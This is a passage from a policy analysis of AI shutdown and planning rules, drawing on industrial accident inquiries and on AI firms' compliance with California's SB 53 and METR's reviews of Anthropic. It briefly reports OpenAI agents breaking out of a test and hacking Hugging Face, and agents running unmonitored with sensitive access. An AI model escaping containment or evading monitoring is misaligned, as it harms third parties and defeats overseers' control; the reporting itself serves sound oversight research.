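A developer could automate shutdown by having a monitoring system stop the model when it detects certain behaviour. Shutdown would then work more like stability control, but false alarms would be much more disruptive. A car that brakes unnecessarily for a moment causes little trouble, whereas an unnecessary shutdown of a popular model cuts off every customer at once. Developers could more easily automate smaller steps, such as pausing a single AI agent or suspending one account, and leave the decision to shut down the whole model to people.

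## What accident investigations show about plans and stop mechanisms

The worst industrial accidents are too rare for statistical studies, but official investigators can examine each one. Investigators can obtain internal documents and question staff, so they often find out whether anyone followed the firm's plan and why a stop mechanism failed or worked late. Five well-documented cases, from offshore oil, nuclear power and automated trading, involve plans, stop mechanisms or both.

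### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a system of written permits to prevent such mistakes, but workers did not follow it properly.

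The stop mechanisms did not contain the fire either. The crew had switched the firefighting pumps from automatic to manual to protect divers near the water intakes, and nobody managed to start them after the explosion. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into pipelines connected to Piper Alpha while it burned. Their managers could have stopped the pumping but hesitated, and Cullen found them poorly prepared for an emergency on another platform.

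Britain responded with both kinds of rule. In 1989 it required emergency valves on the pipelines that serve offshore platforms. In 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, it introduced the safety case, a written argument that an installation is safe. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that its management system can control them. It must also show that the risks are as low as is reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. The operator may not run the installation until the regulator accepts the case. The safety case requirement is a management-based rule, but it is much stricter than California's SB 53, which has no approval step.

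The effect of safety cases is uncertain. Serious leaks of oil and gas became less common on British platforms over the following years, and no accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened there since. But the duty applied to the whole industry within a few years, which left no comparison group, and operators were fitting the new valves and replacing old equipment in the same period. The absence of another disaster is weaker evidence than it seems. If such disasters would have come once every 25 years on average without the new rules (an invented rate), the chance of seeing none in the 38 years since 1988 would still be

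e^(−38/25) = 22%

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The United States had required a stop mechanism on the well and a spill plan from the oil company, BP, and both failed.

The stop mechanism was a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. As a last resort, it had a pair of blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. Investigators concluded that the pipe had bent out of position, so the blades could not close fully. They also found faults in both control units that were supposed to trigger the blades automatically. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed, so they did not try to close it until gas was already rising towards the rig.

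The blowout preventer had passed routine tests, but none of them involved cutting a bent pipe in a well that was blowing out. An AI shutdown drill could also fail to show whether the controls still respond when thousands of runaway agents are overloading them.

BP's spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses and sea otters among the wildlife it might need to protect. Neither lives there, so somebody had evidently copied the passage from a plan for colder waters. The plan also named a scientist as an expert contact although he had died several years earlier. Other large oil companies had filed very similar plans, some of which also listed walruses. These plans complied only on paper, yet federal officials had approved them. A regulator's power to reject weak plans achieves little unless somebody reads the plans closely.

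The government again strengthened both kinds of rule. In October 2010 it required independent checks that a preventer's blades could cut the pipe in use. It also made safety management programmes, previously voluntary, compulsory for offshore operators, and later required outside audits of them. A 2016 rule required equipment that centres the pipe while the blades cut it, which directly addressed the 2010 failure. Later administrations loosened parts of that rule and then tightened some of them again.

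### Two breakers with the same fault

A nuclear reactor has an automatic shutdown system that pushes or drops control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, opening either of two circuit breakers cut the power holding up the rods, and they fell. On 22 and 25 February 1983, the system sent the signal to shut down Unit 1, but neither breaker opened on either day. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. The second time, this took about 30 seconds, and the core was not damaged.

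According to *Issue 75*, a summary by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), poor maintenance had worn out the relays that should have opened the breakers. The NRC had told plants about closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. Staff at Salem did not realise that the system had failed on 22 February until they investigated the second failure.

Salem had two breakers so that one could fail safely. But duplication protects only against faults that strike each part separately, and the same neglect had affected both breakers. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each breaker fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts:

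0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of failures have a cause that disables both breakers, such as bad maintenance. Both then fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, which is 100 times as often:

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

A third identical breaker would hardly help, since the same cause would probably disable it too. A backup that works differently can help a great deal even if it is not very reliable. One that fails once in 100 attempts, for unrelated reasons, would bring the chance of total failure back down to one in a million.

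### The nuclear rule of 1984

Engineers had been arguing about this danger since well before Salem. In the 1970s, some put the chance of a failed shutdown at one in 1,000 per reactor each year and others at less than one in a million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, a history by a group critical of the industry. ("Scram" is the industry's word for an emergency shutdown.)

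In 1981 the Commission asked for comments on three possible rules, which differed in much the same way as today's AI proposals. Its staff wanted each plant to analyse its own weaknesses and decide what to improve. Joseph Hendrie, the Commission's former chairman, preferred a programme for keeping the shutdown system reliable, plus some new equipment. A group of electricity companies proposed a fixed list of equipment for each type and make of reactor. Most commenters were electricity companies, and their most frequent comment was that no rule was needed, but that the fixed list was the best of the three. The companies thus preferred a prescriptive rule to one that gave them more freedom, perhaps because they could predict its cost.

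The staff came to support the fixed list. Minogue (1983), in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, recommended it to the Commission that July, arguing that years of study had made the effects of each change clear and that analyzing every plant separately would be needlessly expensive. He estimated the cost at $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant. He also acknowledged that a fixed list would suit some plants better than others and discourage engineers from looking for better solutions. The decision fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory, since only four companies had designed the reactors, the technology changed slowly, and failures were too rare for the regulator to measure results.

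The rule that followed in 1984 required equipment separate from the main shutdown system. In pressurised-water reactors, the type at Salem, this equipment had to stop the turbine and start an emergency water supply even if the main system failed. Plants with reactors from two manufacturers also installed a second, different shutdown system. Salem's reactors came from a third, Westinghouse. Minogue's paper had proposed extending the second system to Westinghouse plants because of the events at Salem, but the agency's later evaluation does not list that system among the equipment those plants installed.

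Westinghouse plants instead had to change their existing breakers. Each breaker had a second trip device, which had worked when Salem's operators pressed the manual switch but was not connected to the automatic signal. The Commission ordered plants to connect it. The same order, NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), added duties that were more managerial. Plants had to test safety equipment after maintaining it, keep manufacturers' instructions up to date, and find the cause of every unplanned shutdown before restarting. If Salem's staff had done the last of these, they would have discovered the first failure before the second one happened.

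### Did the nuclear rule work?

The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, published in 2003, judged the rule effective and its cost reasonable. The main shutdown system had not failed completely at any American reactor since 1984. The NRC was assessing its own rule, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the NRC's work, agreed with a draft's general conclusions.

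Much of the improvement came from plants having fewer of the disturbances that trigger automatic shutdowns, rather than from the new equipment. These shutdowns fell from about 4 per reactor each year in 1983 to 0.5 from 1997 onward. The Commission had recommended this reduction alongside the rule. A shutdown system that has to work an eighth as often will fail an eighth as often, even if nobody improves it. AI developers could similarly rely less on a stop mechanism by releasing models that need stopping less often, but a shutdown requirement does not make them do this.

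The evaluation could not establish precisely how reliable the shutdown systems were. Its lower and upper estimates of the chance of failure differed by a factor of about 30, and the NRC expected that narrowing the range would take many more years of operation. It also found two problems that the rule had not fully addressed. Plants had begun leaving fuel in the reactor longer, which could distort the fuel assemblies and make control rods enter slowly or incompletely. And in boiling-water reactors, the other main American type, limiting the damage after a failed shutdown still depended heavily on the operators, and plants' estimates of operator reliability varied widely.

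The fuel problem is a warning for AI law because the reactor had changed while its shutdown equipment had not. AI models and the tools they use change much faster than nuclear fuel, so a stop mechanism that passed its test in January may not stop everything a model is doing by June. A developer might also repeat the problem with Salem's breakers by having two ways to stop a model that both depend on the same login system. A fault in that system or an attack on it would disable both. The cloud company's ability to cut the power or the network connection would be a better backup because it works differently.

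### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is the most similar of these industries to AI. Its software makes decisions faster than people can follow. The software also runs on servers the firm controls, so it should be easy to stop.

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, explains how this happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

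Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that detected when a Power Peg order was complete, and did not retest what remained. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When trading began with the new software, that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, where it kept buying and selling because it could no longer detect that orders were complete. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

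Knight was subject to a plan requirement at the time. Since 2011, an SEC rule had required brokers to set up and document risk controls and procedures, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify them every year. The rule also required the controls to achieve certain results, such as blocking orders that would take the firm past a preset limit on its capital. Knight produced a good deal of paperwork under this rule, but much of it was faulty. Its description of its controls left out important systems for almost a year. In its first review, Knight mainly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself went wrong. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply.

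Knight did not act on several warnings. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. Knight accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the $2 million limit would have acted within about a second.

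Knight had no procedure for halting the system and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so its technicians tried to find the fault while trading continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which reactivated Power Peg on those as well. The delay cost about $10 million a minute on average. Knight did have an automatic shutdown, but only for some strategies in a different trading group.

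The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the accident. This supports requiring plans, but much more specific ones than Knight wrote. Knight broke the SEC's rule, so the case does not show that the rule would have failed at a firm that obeyed it. But a firm can neglect such a rule for a long time without consequences. Knight agreed to pay $12 million more than a year after the accident, in the agency's first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

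The case also complicates Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which firms plan voluntarily when they expect it to pay. Good planning would have saved Knight a lot of money, since Knight bore the loss itself and the loss was 38 times the penalty. Its managers apparently underestimated the danger, a misjudgement an AI developer can also make. They had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and had responded by fixing that particular fault.

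### The EU's kill function

The European Union requires trading firms to have the kind of stop that Knight lacked. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm using trading algorithms must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it is connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

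The rule requires a result but leaves the design to the firm. *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains that a firm may combine switches and procedures instead of connecting one button to every system, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all of its orders or any group of them.

Other duties in the regulation make the kill function more likely to work:

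- The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.
- Compliance staff must be able to reach somebody with access to the kill function at all times, or have direct access themselves.
- Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months. It does this outside the live system.
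- It must set limits on orders before it deploys an algorithm, and assess its own compliance every year.

The regulation therefore includes a stop requirement within a larger set of planning duties. The American AI Kill Switch Act does not require regular tests or on-call staff. The duty to trace each order would also be useful in AI, because a developer that can link every action to a particular agent and customer can stop one agent or customer without cutting off the others.

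The kill function cancels only orders that are still waiting, so trades already made stand. Cancelling alone would have done little for Knight, because its orders were turning into trades almost at once and the server kept sending new ones. The firm also has to switch off the algorithm, and a separate article of the regulation requires it to be able to do so where necessary in stressed markets.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

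Britain kept the EU's trading rules after Brexit. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes what happened to the order.

A missing data feed made the error harder to spot. The screen that should have displayed the order's value multiplied the number of units by a default price of minus one. It showed minus 58 million, which looked right to the trader. A box then appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the optional warnings with one click.

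Automatic controls stopped most of the order, as the FCA's figures show:

| What stopped the orders | Value stopped |
|---|---|
| Limits in the order system that the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling began | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | About $25 billion |
| Nothing; sold before the cancellation | $1.4 billion |

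Controls that needed no human decision stopped about 94% of the order. The remaining sales still coincided with a drop of just over 4% in a major European share index within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The monitoring teams did not help. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff on the desk called others in the firm and read the news to find out why the market was falling, but did not connect the fall to Citigroup. A second team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the order was cancelled and followed up four hours later.

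Selling began at 08:56:40. The trader who had made the mistake was the first to notice it, at 09:07, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Noticing the problem took about ten minutes and stopping it took another three and a half, so a faster cancel button could have saved at most about a quarter of the time. The breaches the FCA listed concern weak limits, badly designed warnings and poor monitoring, not a missing kill function.

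Two of those weak limits show how a firm can have a good control and fail to use it. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had had a limit on the total value of a group of orders. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion, which would have blocked the whole $444 billion, but nobody had extended it to the London desk. The London firm introduced the same limit 11 days after the accident, so the obstacle was evidently not technical. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the accident.

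The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for the soundness of large British banks, had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, according to its *Final Notice* (2024). The firm's own auditors had also found weaknesses, and it fixed most of these during the period. But it had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, which might have revealed the gaps between them. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

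AI developers could repeat most of these mistakes. A safety team might relax a monitoring system's threshold during a busy launch and forget to restore it, or leave a holiday shift to people who don't know which alerts matter. A shutdown requirement would not prevent either mistake, and a plan requirement would do so only if someone checked the current settings and watched a real shift.

### What investigators rarely count

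Investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so they see few of the occasions when a plan or a stop mechanism worked. They can therefore easily mistake a common weakness for the cause of an accident. Knight ignored 97 emails on the morning of its collapse, but the SEC's order does not give the number of similar messages Knight's staff had safely ignored on other days. If nearly every firm's paperwork is incomplete, investigators will usually find incomplete paperwork after an accident, even if it does not make accidents more likely.

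Inspections show that firms that have not had an accident can also have faulty documents like Knight's. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms of different sizes. All had adequate pre-trade controls, which check orders before they are sent to the market, but some had out-of-date policies or had left parts of the rules out of their yearly self-assessments. The review reported no specific finding on kill functions. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) similarly reports that most firms in an EU-wide exercise in 2024 had pre-trade controls, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

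Hindsight also makes missed chances look more obvious than they were. Double-checking Knight's eighth server seems obvious now, but a firm has thousands of such steps and cannot check them all twice. The trading cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the regulators' account of what went wrong.

Nuclear regulators partly avoid these problems because they record the shutdowns that work as well as those that fail. An AI law could do the same by making developers report every drill and every real stop. Suppose twelve developers each held a drill every month and all 144 drills in a year succeeded. Statisticians use a simple rule for such cases: if nothing has failed in *n* independent attempts, the failure rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3/*n*. Here that is

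3 ÷ 144 = 2.1%

A regulator would have that estimate within a year, without waiting for a disaster. The estimate would apply only to conditions like those in the drills, and it would exclude the time taken to notice a fault, such as the ten minutes when Citigroup's staff did not notice anything was wrong. To measure that time, officials would have to create a harmless fault without warning and record how long the developer took to find it.

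## How AI companies have behaved under plan and audit requirements

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 was the only American plan requirement for frontier developers to have taken effect, and it had been in force for eleven months. The largest developers had been writing plans voluntarily since 2023, so any effect of the law has to appear as a change from what they were already doing.

### Promises before the law

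Sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, promising among other things to test their models and protect the model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on 30 indicators, each a phrase quoted from the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator that public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

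These scores measure only published evidence of good conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences.

Other researchers graded the frontier safety frameworks themselves. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria, including whether a framework would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Their scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so part of the shortfall came from companies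 not adopting practices that others already used. Hardly any had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said when they would pause development. The standard is harsh, since nuclear and aviation firms have had decades to learn how to measure their risks.

The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) are a convenient baseline because they came out in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. The last column of the table comes from the institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which assessed how far companies had carried out a pledge to publish and follow a framework.

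| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Framework carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Mostly, according to the company |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | Unclear |
| Meta | D | D+ | Unclear |
| xAI | D | D+ | Mostly, according to the company |

The Chinese developer Z.ai got a D- for its framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got an F. xAI had a weaker framework than OpenAI but reported carrying out a larger share of it, which is easier when a framework requires less. Under SB 53, a company in xAI's position could therefore be at less legal risk than one in OpenAI's.

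The pledge led many companies to publish frameworks. Sixteen companies made it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). SB 53 passed partly because it was close to what these companies already did. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. Rules chosen in this way are likely to have small effects, at least at first.

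### One plan for the state and another for the public

In December 2025, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its plan under SB 53. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be. According to the technology site TensorFeed, OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, adding a Frontier Governance Framework to its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

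The split between a binding framework and a voluntary one is the clearest change in behaviour that SB 53 seems to have caused. A company with a single framework has to keep every promise in it or risk a fine, so having two lets it put the promises it is sure of in the binding document and its ambitions in the voluntary one. That fits Coglianese and Lazer's worry about penalties. The voluntary document still carries some legal risk, because SB 53 also forbids misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

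Anthropic had said that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. Eight weeks after the law took effect, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (dated 24 February 2026), the company openly dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, later listed this among the company's failings and charged that its compliance framework contains nothing binding about models it uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

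If Calvin is right about internal use, the gap matters because internal use is one of the ten topics that SB 53 requires a framework to address.

The argument for version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is that promises a company won't keep have little value. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, accepts this argument on balance and welcomes two additions, regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap. It also warns that other developers may use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

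Companies were also revising their frameworks before the law. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had apparently dropped an early promise about its next tier of safeguards. The policy's version page did not highlight the change, but it linked to a marked-up file that discussed it. Revisions have since become more frequent. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the policy's first 29 months and five more between February and July 2026. Frequent changes may mean that a company is learning, but they make it harder for outsiders to know which promise applied when a model came out.

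The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws prompted some of this work. The index also found that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. SB 53 lets companies leave most of these missing items vague.

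### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

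OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Calvin read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release and could not prove that the model lacked autonomy.

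OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The introduction to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A model might do that and still fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but an outsider cannot tell where OpenAI draws the line.

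The California Attorney General's Office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public could not tell whether officials were investigating OpenAI or had decided that the company was right.

The episode is evidence both for and against plan requirements. A small group with no special access compared two public documents and found a possible breach within days. Before SB 53, the finding would only have embarrassed OpenAI, but now it might lead to a fine. However, the dispute depends on what one passage means and whether a model has an ability nobody can measure well. OpenAI wrote the passage and designed the tests, and no California official is responsible for deciding such questions before a case reaches court. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to require companies to define the triggers in their frameworks,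 so they would have to settle the meaning before a model was ready for release.

### Incidents and what companies disclosed

Nobody outside the government knows how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are confidential until the state publishes its first totals. The reports may not include a well-known incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The state said this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A low total in the first year would be hard to interpret, because developers might have had few serious incidents or many that the definition excludes.

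Companies have volunteered some information that the law does not clearly require. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. It raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

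The classifier gap is the AI equivalent of Citigroup's forgotten trading threshold. For nearly a year, one of Anthropic's safeguards did not do everything the company's plan relied on it to do. SB 53's definition of an incident does not obviously cover a lapse like this if nobody gets hurt, so the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to look and then to publish what it found. A developer that looked less carefully would have had nothing to disclose and would have seemed safer.

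### New York and the European Union so far

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, so it has no compliance record, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties on AI companies only since August 2026.

Most leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the EU's voluntary code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still published a fuller framework in 2026, as the signatories did. This shows that a company can write a framework without signing the code, but not whether signing matters, since Meta is also subject to the AI Act itself and to SB 53. Because the same few companies face all of these laws at nearly the same time, researchers have little hope of separating the laws' effects by comparing companies.

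### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's claims

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has tried more than once to check Anthropic's claims about its own safety. The reviews were voluntary and covered risk reports that Anthropic writes under its own voluntary policy, so they show what a capable outsider can learn when the company cooperates. A company might cooperate less with a legally required audit.

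Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, Anthropic's conclusion will become less reliable as its models improve, even if the company keeps following the same procedure.

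METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert could not have reached that conclusion from the published report. This is good evidence that an auditor with internal access can reveal information that a duty to publish would not.

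The review relied on the report alone, so the reviewers could test Anthropic's reasoning but not whether its facts were true or complete. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and METR changed only some wording and minor points of method after the company commented. A veto can still distort the record even when a company leaves published reviews intact, because the public does not hear about the reviews it suppresses.

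METR had far more access for its next review, including extensive data that Anthropic does not publish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Crossing that threshold, like meeting the trigger in OpenAI's framework, is supposed to change what the company does, yet METR and Anthropic could reach different conclusions from much the same evidence.

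The public can't judge who was right. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions instead of Anthropic's. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

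### How independent METR is

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Kanehiro Akinai reported for a Japanese news site that, from 15 October, six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, on company computers and in company offices (春夏冬, 2026). Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto their publication of a risk analysis, although the November redactions show that it can still withhold evidence.

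*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. METR also has less power than a bank supervisor, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

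Rif Saurous of METR told the Senate about "soft pressure" on auditors, according to Lost Coast Outpost, and his testimony suggests the same weakness. In Gujarat, auditors depended on the plants for their fees, while AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as fees. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not remove their dependence for access, but a legal right of entry would.

METR's reviews are some evidence against the gloomiest view, that evaluators only want to please the company. An evaluator like that would probably not have called Anthropic's report far from adequate, or suggested that Anthropic had missed its own warning threshold. An earlier METR review may also have changed the company's document. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of the February risk report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But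 METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in both of its reviews of the August report. An honest evaluator would do that if the rating were correct, and so would one that was willing to criticise methods but reluctant to call the company's models dangerous. The researchers in the Gujarat experiment could tell the two kinds of auditor apart because a second team repeated the measurements, but nobody has yet repeated METR's.

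METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. No American law required them to accept an outside assessment. A voluntary scheme cannot require companies to take part, and those that expect a bad result are the most likely to decline.

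### Hiring algorithms in New York City

A longer record of compulsory AI audits exists in a different field. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor works out an impact ratio, the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is

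0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and go on using the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Employers without these documents may still have complied, because New York City's rules cover a hiring tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human judgement. Some employers use no such tool. Others, whose recruiters also read the applications, can conclude that their tool isn't covered without having to tell anyone.

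The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool the law covers. If only 20 did, the 18 published audits would mean that 90% complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 9%. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer complied with the law or broke it.

Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, and a cautious lawyer might well advise them not to publish. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

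The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it weak. The city department in charge had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools did not reach the right place. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. In Gujarat, too, the second check found far more than the first. The New York violations are only potential, however, because the state's auditors knew no more about how employers used the tools than Wright's students did.

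Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law because applicants rarely know that software rejected them unless the employer sends the required notice, and an employer that ignores the law will not send it. SB 53 also depends on tips, but groups like the Midas Project can at least read the published frameworks.

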